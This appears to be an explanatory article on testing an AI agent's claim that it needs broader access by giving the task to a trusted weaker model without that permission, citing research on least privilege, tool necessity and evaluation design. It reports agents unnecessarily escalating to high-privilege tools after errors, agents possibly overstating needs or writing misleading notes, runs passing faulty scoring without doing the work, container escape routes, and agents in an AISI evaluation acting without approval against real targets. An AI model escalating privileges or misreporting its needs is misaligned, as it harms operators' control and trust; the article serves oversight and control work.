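# Trial runs with a trusted AI model as a test of another agent's claim that it needs more access

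## What is claimed, and what a trial run can test

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools that read files, run code, query databases and send messages. The operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent, decides which tools and data it may use. Sometimes an agent stops partway and reports that it cannot finish without a further permission. The operator must then grant or refuse it, often knowing less about the details of the task than the agent does. One way to check the agent's report first is a trial run, in which the operator gives the same task to a different model that they trust more and withholds the permission.

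Suppose an online shop has set a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some invoices show the wrong total. The agent can read the source code, run the tests and query a staging database, which mimics the live system but holds invented customers. It reports that it cannot find the fault without the production database, which holds the real orders, and asks for read and write access to it. We call this agent the requesting agent. It is a strong model that the shop does not fully trust. The shop also has a trusted model, which is weaker but which the shop judges unlikely to work against it. The shop gives the trusted model only the bug report, the code, the tests and the staging database. If the trusted model finds that the program rounds discounts twice, and the corrected program produces the right totals, the shop has fixed the bug without anyone touching the production database. If the trusted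 model gives up, the shop usually learns much less.

The trial gives evidence about the necessity claim, which is that no available method completes the task without the requested permission. An agent that asks for access may mean only that it has not managed the task so far, or that real data would make the work faster. Either can be true while the necessity claim is false. Whether the necessity claim is true also depends on how the operator words the task and the permission. Correcting the rounding may not require real orders, but finding out which past customers overpaid certainly does, and even that requires permission only to read the production database, not to write to it.

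Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the whole procedure. Conclusions about trial runs are therefore inferred from related research on how agents use the permissions they hold, what happens when researchers take tools away, and how much a model's results vary between attempts.

### Least privilege

The case for checking such requests goes back to least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when the program isn't hostile. An agent with write access to production can corrupt real orders by mistake, which confining it to staging would prevent. Least privilege also leaves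 investigators fewer programs to audit if someone has misused a privilege.

Because the definition uses the word "necessary", somebody has to judge what the job needs. Under another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, access is denied unless someone makes the case for granting it. One reason is that people soon notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, because work stops, but may not notice for a long time when it wrongly allows access, because everything still runs. A trial run would fit what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that makes room for human judgement about the need.

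What an AI agent needs can change from one request to the next. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One of their examples is a skill for analysing code repositories that also collects information about the host computer and sends its report to an outside address. Those actions are part of the job if the user asked for them, but excessive if the user only wanted a local summary of recent changes. They counted an action as excessive if the task could be completed without it, or if the user's request did not authorise it. They confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 publicly available skills, roughly one in ten, took excessive actions on at least some tasks. A trial run can test only whether the task can be completed without the action. An agent may need data that its operator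 has no right to show it, and a trial run cannot settle what the operator should do then.

### What makes a model trusted

A trusted model is one that is expected to behave well, whatever its ability. In practice, more capable models are harder to trust, because a model's limits are among the better reasons anyone currently has for trusting it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of the Claude models assessed the dangers of its own systems, includes a long argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first claim in that argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In an outside review for the evaluation organisation METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk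 of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report alone.

METR was assessing a company's models for catastrophic risk rather than picking a model for trial runs, but the reasoning seems to apply here too. If the main reason to trust a model is that it cannot do very much, that reason weakens with each improvement. The model an operator can most easily vouch for will then tend to be a less capable one. Older models also have longer records of use, which is another reason to choose them. This leaves a capability gap between the requesting agent and the trusted model. Researchers can measure the size of that gap on real tasks, and it matters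 a good deal when interpreting a failed trial.

The shop could avoid the gap by telling the requesting agent to try again without the permission. If the agent succeeds, it did not need the permission. If it fails, the shop cannot tell whether it was unable to do the work or did not try hard enough, and an agent that wanted the access for some other purpose would have reason not to try the alternatives. When a trusted model fails, the shop can at least assume that it made a sincere attempt, though it may not be good enough for the work.

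### Why the agent's word is not enough

An operator can want this check without suspecting the requesting agent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) hold that the agent that plans the work is not an inherently trusted decision-maker and that each action it proposes needs its own check. This is partly because agents read emails, web pages and tool output, any of which may contain instructions planted by a stranger. Such instructions could lead an agent to request database access. Wu and colleagues point out that well-meaning developers can also cause trouble by writing skills with overly broad instructions.

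More direct evidence comes from experiments that gave agents a choice of tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government services. Each scenario has a user's request and six tools, any one of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools with narrow permissions. The other three go further: they use administrator rights, skip validation, affect more people or systems, expose more data, or make permanent changes where temporary ones would do. The researchers kept a tool only if two AI judges both rated it fully sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios where an ordinary tool fell short. An agent that picked a high-privilege tool therefore did not need it.

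In the simulation, the first call to each ordinary tool also returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being briefly unavailable. A second call to the same tool succeeded. High-privilege tools worked on the first call. Agents had five turns. The main measure was the share of scenarios in which an agent used a high-privilege tool while at least one ordinary tool remained untried.

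Of the eleven models, six did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B with 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B with 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures of ordinary tools made this more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one case, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course, and the ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with a request to try again. The model immediately switched to an administrative tool that forced the enrolment past every check, although it had not yet tried two other ordinary tools.

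Nothing in these runs suggests malice, and training against malice did not reliably reduce unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. Yang and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. Unnecessary use of high-privilege tools fell slightly in the first model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, but rose in the second, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, but the three small models that received it still used these tools unnecessarily at rates between about 19% and 40%.

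An easier remedy might be to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions: no signal, an instruction to follow least privilege, a label on every tool giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, both the instruction and the labels, and irrelevant labels that gave response times in the same format. In the table, "early escalation" is Yang and colleagues' measure, and "finished safely" means the agent completed the task without any high-privilege tool. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

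| Model | Early escalation: no signal | Labels | Labels and instruction | Finished safely: no signal | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
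| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Labels cut early escalation by as much as 19.3 percentage points, and the irrelevant labels did not reduce it significantly on any model. But the labels mostly changed when the agents escalated. On one task, publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels turned to a powerful tool after one ordinary tool returned an error. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then turned to the same powerful tool. It called the first tool again only when the instruction was added, and that call worked. An agent that reports that nothing works after trying every ordinary tool once would sound quite convincing, but in this benchmark its report would always be false.

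It is unclear how far these rates can be relied on. The two teams got very different figures for Llama-3.1-8B, 55.9% and 12.9%, and Parkinson and colleagues note that their decoding, tool order and serving differed from the original. The errors were scripted, and neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026. Most importantly for trial runs, the agents already had the powerful tools, so none had to ask an operator for access or argue that it was necessary. The experiments show that agents often use privileges they do not need, especially after a setback. The same agents would probably also overstate their needs in a request, but neither team measured this.

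### What a success proves and what a failure proves

An agent that claims it needs more access is claiming that no method can complete the task with its current permissions. One successful example is enough to refute this. If the trusted model corrects the invoices using only the code and the staging database, the claim is false, no matter how many other attempts failed or how much stronger the requesting agent is. The example counts only if the corrected invoices are right and the model stayed within the restriction.

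A failed trial run does not prove that the agent needs more access, because it rules out only what the trusted model tried, in the way that it tried it. Proving the need by trial would require showing that the attempts covered every possible method. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar difficulty in security, where proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

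A failed trial can still support the agent's claim that it needs the permission. How much support it gives depends on the trial's sensitivity, q, which is the probability that the trial succeeds if the task can be done without the permission. When a skilled model has plenty of time for an easy task, q is high, and a failure would be surprising unless the agent was right. When a poor model attempts a hard task, q is low, because the model would probably fail even if the permission were unnecessary.

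Even a well-behaved model can score low on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of early escalation in both studies, yet with no signal it safely finished only 11.9% of the 544 scenarios, all of which could be finished safely. In most of them, according to Parkinson and colleagues, it tried each ordinary tool once, met three temporary errors, stopped and reported the problem. The least-privilege instruction, which includes advice to retry, raised the figure to 30.0%. The simulation made every first call fail and left the powerful tools within reach, so these percentages are not estimates of q for a real trial. They do suggest that q depends on the model's instructions as well as the model, and that a change of wording can more than double it.

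Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the necessity claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the trial must fail, so failure has probability 1. If the claim is false, the trial fails with probability 1 − q. The likelihood ratio of a failure is therefore 1/(1 − q).

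Suppose the shop starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and puts q at 0.3. A failed trial then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises the shop's confidence that the agent needs production access from 50% to about 59%. If q were 0.9, the ratio would be 10 and the confidence would rise to about 91%. A valid success has a likelihood ratio of zero whatever the value of q, so it lowers the probability to zero unless the shop was already certain. But the operator may mistake a bad result for a good one, so the ratio for an apparent success is somewhat above zero.

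An operator's own record of past requests, and of which ones turned out to need the access, would be a better guide to the starting odds than ToolPrivBench. Yang and colleagues built every scenario in ToolPrivBench so that the extra privilege was unnecessary, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real requests are justified.

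## How to set up and run the trial

A request for "read and write access to production" is too vague to test. Before the trusted model starts, the organization has to turn the request into a claim that a run could contradict, build a copy of the environment without the requested access, and check that the copy and the scoring work. It also has to decide how many times the model may try and for how long.

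### Rewriting the request as a claim

A testable claim specifies the permission, the end state that counts as done, the standard of quality and the budget. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, uses a similar format for test cases, with entries for the task, the allowed tools, the budgets and a check on the outcome. The shop might write: "Without reading the production database, nobody can change the billing program so that all 40 sample invoices show the right total and every existing test still passes, using at most 20 million tokens." Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and evaluators often use them to measure a model's effort.

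The permission should be as narrow as the agent's argument allows. Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which an operator can apply least privilege to an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the call may act on, how much of the result comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives. The shop's agent asked for the whole database. If it argues that the invented customers in staging never trigger the fault, that would justify at most reading some recent orders with the names blanked out. If a trial without any production access succeeds, the shop can refuse both the broad and the narrow request. If it fails, the shop still doesn't know which part of the access was missing, but it can run another trial that adds only the blanked-out orders.

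The end state should cover what must stay the same as well as what must change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks that scores both. Its scoring program collects every change the agent made, replays the changes on the original data and checks whether the result meets the goal. It then checks whether the agent had authority for each change, including those not mentioned in the goal. It ignores the agent's account of its work. For the shop, a corrected program that also wipes the discount codes should fail.

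The check must also be hard to satisfy by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns against scoring that only searches an answer for the right text, because an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. For example, if the task were to find the orders with wrong totals, a list of all orders would pass.

For work that has no simple right answer, the shop can set a passing threshold. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, passes a task only if its weighted score reaches 85% and no single component scores below 3. The second condition prevents a good layout from making up for a wrong figure. The shop should set its threshold before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a disappointing answer was nearly good enough or a decent one was not.

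The budget separates access that is necessary from access that only saves effort. Suppose the trusted model fixes the bug using the staging database and 15 million tokens, but would have needed only 2 million with real orders. The shop may think production access is worth having to save 13 million tokens, but the claim that it is necessary is false. The claim is also false if the fix meets the standard and real data would only have made it slightly better. The budget in the claim should therefore be the most the shop would spend to avoid granting the access, which may be much more than the job would normally cost.

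### Building a copy without the permission

Every attempt should start from the same state. A previous run may have left behind a half-finished correction or a saved query result, which would give the next run a head start, or it may have damaged the staging data, which would make the next run fail through no fault of the model. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a test kit for small coding agents that gives each attempt a new container (a sealed-off software environment) with no network connection and limited memory and disk space.

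The restriction has to be in the environment itself, because an instruction not to use the production database leaves the database within reach. Removing the obvious route may not be enough either. Nguyen's first container runner passed all 52 of its scripted escape tests, yet independent checks found four serious weaknesses, and the total reached nine over seven versions. The attacks worked through things the host machine shared with the container, such as files the host later opened or the server running the model, and none broke the container's own restrictions. The shop should look for similar indirect routes to production data, such as a password in a settings file, a backup of real orders on a shared drive, or a reporting tool that queries production on the user's behalf.

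Everything else should stay the same, which is hard to ensure. In Nguyen's first setup, the model's name on the server contained "gemma4", so the agent software labelled tool results differently from the official scorer's setup. The model was reading different text, but every run still finished and received a score. The difference wasn't apparent from the scores either, since the altered setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two runs, and the official hardware solved 4 and 4. Nguyen found such differences by comparing the requests sent to the model. In the shop's case, the test suite might log in to production when it starts, so removing the password would stop every test from running. A trial that failed for that reason would not show whether the bug can be fixed without real orders.

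Nguyen also had two agents attempt 30 coding tasks with the test-running programs hidden. One agent solved 19 tasks without them and 17 with them, and the other solved 17 both times. With so few tasks, and with the two conditions run in different sessions, Nguyen could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a developer asked beforehand would probably have said the agents needed those programs.

### PRISM: measuring necessity by taking tools away

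The published work closest to a trial run appears to be a study from November 2026. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, wanted to decide before an agent starts work which tools it should have, so that an attacker who takes control of it can do less damage. Their method treats the need for a tool as something to find out by experiment. They reset a simulated environment, remove the tool from the agent's list, let the agent attempt the task and score the result. They define the necessity of a tool for a task as a difference between two probabilities:

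necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

The agent's other tools are the same in both cases. A necessity of 0 means that removing the tool makes no difference, and a necessity of 1 means that the agent always succeeds with it and never without it.

Luo and colleagues' main example is an operations assistant with 47 tools for running commands, managing cloud files, tracking issues, messaging and email. One of its regular jobs is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. They ran 64 such interventions on this job. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05, and removing the tool that creates issues cut it to 0.08, so the two tools' necessities are 0.88 and 0.85. Removing the command terminal did not change the success rate beyond noise, although the agent had used it to search the logs in 31% of runs.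 Without the terminal, the agent read a copy of the same logs through the cloud file tool.

The assistant could do without its terminal because the cloud file tool could reach the logs, though an operator who looked only at the records of past runs could easily have concluded otherwise. The result might well have been different if both tools had been missing. Whether an agent needs a permission depends on what else is available to it, which is a reason to remove only the disputed permission in a trial run.

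The necessity claim is stricter than Luo and colleagues' measure. A tool with a necessity of 0.88 is essential in practice, but a success rate of 0.05 without it means that a few runs still passed. Either those runs were scored incorrectly or the agents occasionally found another way to do the job. If even one of those successes was real, the necessity claim was false. Luo and colleagues could average over the unusual successes, but an operator should read each one.

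Testing every combination of tools would take far too many runs. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a predictor that takes a task description and a list of available tools and estimates the chance of success. They trained it on 512 runs for each of three benchmarks, which together hold 325 tasks and 160 tools. The method favoured runs where the predictor was unsure, where risky tools were available and where few tools remained. They then compared its predictions with 5,312 results from actual runs, and did the same for simpler methods:

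| Method | Accuracy with one or two tools removed (%) | Accuracy with only 20–40% of tools left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents used the tool | 66.8 | 55.4 |
| Asking the agent's own model | 72.1 | 64.9 |
| PRISM's trained predictor | 88.7 | 81.4 |

The second row is the most relevant to requests for access. When Luo and colleagues simply asked the models, the answers were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and more often when few tools remained. None of the models was asking for a permission or had anything to gain from its answer, so the errors presumably came from poor judgement about the task. An agent with a reason to exaggerate could do worse. However, the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all far behind those of late 2026. Newer models may judge their needs better, and they may also find more ways round a missing tool, which would make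 fewer tools necessary.

All three benchmarks are simulations. Luo and colleagues caution that the simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so a task that looks feasible without a particular tool in simulation may need that tool in production. The predictor was least accurate on ToolEmu (84.3%), the benchmark that supplied the operations assistant. A shop with a single disputed request doesn't need a predictor, since it can run the task without the permission and check the result.

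### Control runs

Before relying on any result, the shop should check that its test can tell success from failure. Three runs with predictable results do most of this work:

| Run | Expected result | Likely fault if the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| A known good solution | Pass | The scoring is too strict, or the copy is broken |
| An empty answer | Fail | The scoring is too lax, or the task was already done |
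| The trusted model with the permission | Success | The model cannot do the rest of the work, or the copy is broken |

The first two need no model and very few resources. Nguyen graded 580 coding tasks twice, once with their reference solutions and once with no solution. Every reference solution passed, but one task also passed with no solution, so Nguyen removed it.

A scoring fault can be much bigger than that and still go unnoticed. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a benchmark in which agents handle requests from a shop's simulated customers by editing a database. The scoring function carried out the correct solution in the same database to work out what it should look like, and did not undo the changes. The function's own result was correct, but Chen's test software read the database again after each session, found the correct solution there and gave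 the agent credit for it. An agent that only said goodbye would have passed. When Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents, and the agent that had ranked first came third.

Chen then planted faults in scoring programs to find out which checks would catch them. Of the 57 cases where the fault made a detectable difference, 15 were caught only because a run passed when it should have failed. These included runs where the agent did nothing and runs where it announced the right result without making the change. Running the reference solution caught nothing that the other checks had missed, but Chen had eight checks and a shop may have only two or three. Another of Chen's checks submits a correct answer in slightly different wording, which must pass. This would help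 the shop find out if its scoring rejects "12.50 GBP" because it expects "£12.50".

Unlike a benchmark task, a disputed task has no known solution that the shop can use to check its setup. If the shop already had a fix that an engineer made without production data, the agent's claim that it needs the data would be false and the shop could skip the trial. The shop can instead put an old billing bug from its records back into the copy and confirm that the old fix passes. This tests both the environment and the scoring, though on a slightly different problem. The shop can also have an accountant work out the 40 totals by hand and feed them to the scoring program, which tests only the scoring.

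The trusted model's control run, in which it has the permission, needs the same instructions, budget and number of attempts as the trial. It also needs a fresh session, so that nothing the model reads in production carries over. The control run shows whether the model can do the rest of the work, and a failed trial means much less if the model also fails with the permission. However, Luo and colleagues note that an extra tool occasionally lowers an agent's success rate by giving it more options, so a control run can fail where a trial would have succeeded.

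The shop can run the trial first and do the control run only if the trial fails, because a valid success refutes the claim without any comparison. This order is also safer. The control run gives a model the access that the shop is reluctant to grant, and even a trusted model can make mistakes or follow planted instructions.

A test can also affect people outside it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had acted without approval against real people and organisations. It later described security changes to its testing environments. The agents were working on hacking tasks, and one of the models, Mythos 5, was far stronger than an operator would normally choose for a trial run. The incident still shows that an experienced evaluator can misjudge how well its test environment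 contains a model.

The shop can reduce the danger by giving the trusted model a read-only snapshot of the production database in a container with no network connection, and deleting the snapshot afterwards. The model then can't alter live orders, but it can still see customers' details, so the shop should blank out whatever the task doesn't require. A snapshot doesn't work for permissions such as sending payments or emails. For those, the best available substitute is probably a stand-in service that accepts and records each request without sending anything.

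### Prompts, tools and tuning

Evaluation organisations have a routine for giving a model a fair chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, gives one public description of it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and passes results back to it) and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then does six independent runs of each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time for each run.

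After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs that earned a good score without doing the task as intended. In theory, about 1,000 runs take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and some tasks turn out to need repair. A team with one task has much less to run, but someone still has to read the results.

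The shop could use a handful of past billing bugs as the development set, to find out which coding tool the trusted model works best with and whether to instruct it to retry after an error.

In older guidance, METR (2024) separated spurious failures from real ones. An evaluator may repair a spurious failure, such as a missing software package, even during the final test. Real failures come from the model's own limits, and the evaluator should try to reduce them on the development set and then leave the rest alone. METR's *autonomy evals guide* explains that excusing real failures makes the model look more capable than it is, while overlooking failures that were easy to fix makes it look less capable.

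A trial run can be less strict about hints, because the necessity claim is about the task and not about the model. If an engineer suggests that the trusted model look at how the program rounds discounts, and the model then corrects the invoices, they have still completed the task without production access. The hint would spoil the result only if the engineer had learned it from production. If the shop estimates the trial's sensitivity from past tasks that the model solved with hints, however, the estimate will be too high for a trial without them.

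Reading the failures is often more useful than counting them. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends running attempts in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening a text editor it could not operate, a problem unrelated to the task's difficulty. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes a similar case for reading records of whole runs, because a pass rate can hide software bugs and how the model went about its work.

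### Budget and number of attempts

A token budget that is too small can make a feasible task look impossible. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, at least for software and cybersecurity tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. Around 8% of the tasks in one AISI cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. If the shop's engineers think the invoice bug would take one of them half a day, a budget of 200,000 tokens would be far too low.

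AISI is trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve new tasks. The shop could do something similar with its past bugs, doubling the token budget until the trusted model stops solving more of them. If the model is still solving more bugs at the largest budget the shop can afford, a failed trial may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

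It helps to record why each run stopped, because more tokens might rescue a run that used up its budget, but a run that keeps producing the same wrong answer probably needs a fresh start or different instructions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with very large budgets and five runs per task in each condition. They ended a run early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. In the condition where models learned whether each answer was right, about 39% of failed runs on the command-line tasks in TerminalBench had used up their tokens. On the software engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of failed runs had, and nearly all the others had begun to repeat themselves.

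A fixed number of tokens can go into one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that, at the largest budgets, ten short runs solved more tasks than one long run, with success rising from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. But splitting helped only once the total budget reached somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that need no tools, it helped from about 219,000 tokens. Fixing a bug is more like the first two benchmarks, so the shop should make sure each run is long enough before paying for more runs.

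Feedback also affects results. On SWE-Bench Pro, letting the model resubmit added 16.0 percentage points when it learned whether its answer was right and 12.7 when it did not. If the requesting agent could check its work against sample invoices, the trusted model should be able to do the same. The shop should keep some invoices back for the final scoring, since a model can fit a program to the examples it has seen.

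Six attempts, the number METR uses, are a reasonable default. The shop shouldn't count a run that broke off because a server crashed. *EverydayBench* discards such runs and repeats them until one finishes cleanly. It does the same with runs that exceed the time limit, whereas Nguyen counts those as unsolved. For a trial run it seems best to list them separately, because they are better evidence about the budget than about the permission. If all six runs fail for the same reason, they are weaker evidence than six independent failures.

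Evaluators can stop early when more runs would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a free tool for this purpose. After each batch of runs, it calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops testing when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. A cautious user can first apply it to finished results, then have it report when it would have stopped during a full evaluation, and only then allow it to stop runs.

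Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on nine evaluations, each with about 200 items and ten repeats per item. The method saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores very little. The savings were smaller for pass-or-fail scoring, at 59% to 84%, than for scores on a continuous scale. Pilditch expects smaller savings in evaluations with fewer items or repeats. The method requires the items to be in random order.

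Six attempts at one disputed task are too few for optstop to estimate the success rate precisely. The target in its tests was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. If the shop starts with no opinion about the success rate, six failures in six runs leave an interval from almost 0 to about 45%. It would take at least 80 failures in a row to reach the target.

Pilditch distinguishes stopping rules that wait for a precise estimate, like optstop's, from rules that stop once the evidence decides between two hypotheses. The second kind suits a trial run better because the shop is testing the necessity claim. The shop can stop at the first success that survives a careful check, and otherwise finish the planned runs. Stopping early this way does not distort a calculation with Bayes' rule, which depends only on the results, not on why the shop stopped. If the shop has enough past tasks,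 it could still use optstop beforehand to measure how often the trusted model solves them.

### The requesting agent's notes

The requesting agent has already worked on the task, so its notes could save the trusted model a long search. They may list the files that calculate the discounts, the test orders the agent tried and the errors it got. A weaker model might succeed only with this help. But the agent probably also wrote that the fault cannot be found with the staging database. A trusted model that believes this may not look for the fault there, and an agent that wanted the access for some other reason could write its notes to discourage it from looking.

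No study appears to have measured how such notes affect a trial run. The nearest evidence comes from a check on the scoring in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). A script that always gave the correct response completed 200 of 200 test episodes, but the same script completed none of 15 when placed behind a deliberately corrupted module. This result is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because a language model will sometimes question what it receives, which a script cannot do.

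The shop can run three of its six attempts without the agent's notes and three with only the commands the agent ran and the output it received. Someone should first remove the agent's conclusions and anything that reads like an instruction. The shop should also repeat a few of the commands in the copy to check that the output is genuine. A success in either group refutes the claim that the agent needs production access, because the agent wrote its notes without that access. If only the runs without notes succeed, the shop should check whether the notes misled the others.

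## What it shows when the trusted model succeeds

One valid success refutes the claim that the agent needs more access, even if the trusted model fails to fix the invoice bug five times and succeeds only on the sixth attempt. The five failures suggest that this model rarely finds the fix, which may matter if similar bugs appear later.

The success also makes it likely that the requesting agent, which is stronger, could have done the same. But the success refutes the agent's claim even if the trusted model stumbled on a method that the requesting agent would never have found.

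### What makes a success valid

A success is valid if the model reached the end state named in the claim, the result met the quality standard, the restriction held for the whole run, and the copy resembled the real setting closely enough for the result to apply there. The shop should check all four before it tells anyone that the claim is false.

To check the end state, an engineer can apply the model's change to a fresh copy and rerun the scoring. Otherwise the invoices may come out right only because of something the model left in its own container, such as a corrected total typed straight into the staging database. The invoices the shop kept back are the most useful for this check, because a program with the answers to the other invoices written into it would fail on them.

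Code that passes the tests may still not meet the quality standard. METR (2026) studied AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The developers who maintain those projects would have rejected roughly half of the changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

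The shop should give the trusted model a chance to revise its work. If an engineer rejects the first version because nobody could maintain it, and the model then writes an acceptable one, still without production access, the success counts.

Checking the restriction means reading the log of the successful run to see where the model got its information. If it reached real orders by some indirect route, the fix may still be good, but the run doesn't show whether anyone could have found it without those orders. The shop should close the route and repeat the trial. The same applies if a colleague looked in production to answer one of the model's questions.

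The program might still work in staging but fail on real orders, perhaps because no staging customer paid partly with a gift card. An engineer can check by running the corrected program over a day's real orders and comparing the totals, without giving any agent access. One such check at the end does no harm. But if the engineer reports each wrong total to the model and the model keeps adjusting the program to match, the trial has used information from production, and the shop no longer knows whether the task is possible without it.

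### A task wrongly classed as impossible

People can think a task is impossible because they have a particular operation in mind rather than its result. Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, tested how well agents could use ordinary software through its API, the interface that other programs use instead of screens and buttons. One application was BookStack, which organisations use to write and share documentation. On screen, a user can restore an earlier version of a page, but the API has no command for this, so Peng put the task in a group that agents were expected to fail.

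An agent completed the task anyway by restoring the original content with the ordinary page-editing command. Peng's scoring program checked only the state of the page, not the agent's report or the command it had used, so the run passed. Peng then removed the task from the group because the API supports page editing, which is enough to reach the required end state. No agent solved any of the other 19 tasks in the group, but that has no bearing on this one.

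If the agent had asked for access to the screen interface, it would have been right that the API lacks a restore command but wrong that it needed one. An operator can easily build the same mistake into a trial by wording the claim so that the agent must "use the restore function", because no run without that function can then succeed. If the claim is instead that the page must have the text it had on Monday, a run can succeed by editing the page.

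Sometimes the operation is part of what the operator wants. A company with strict rules on records might need the page's history to show a formal restore, which an ordinary edit might not provide. Or the company might have withheld the restore function because it did not want agents rolling pages back at all. The edit would then have the effect that the restriction was supposed to prevent, and the company should count the run as a false success.

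Peng raises the related concern that designers who leave a function out of an API may assume that agents cannot get the same result another way. Peng presents this as a structural risk and does not estimate how common it is. The experiment did not test a withheld permission, because its agents held administrator credentials.

### How much a reported success is worth

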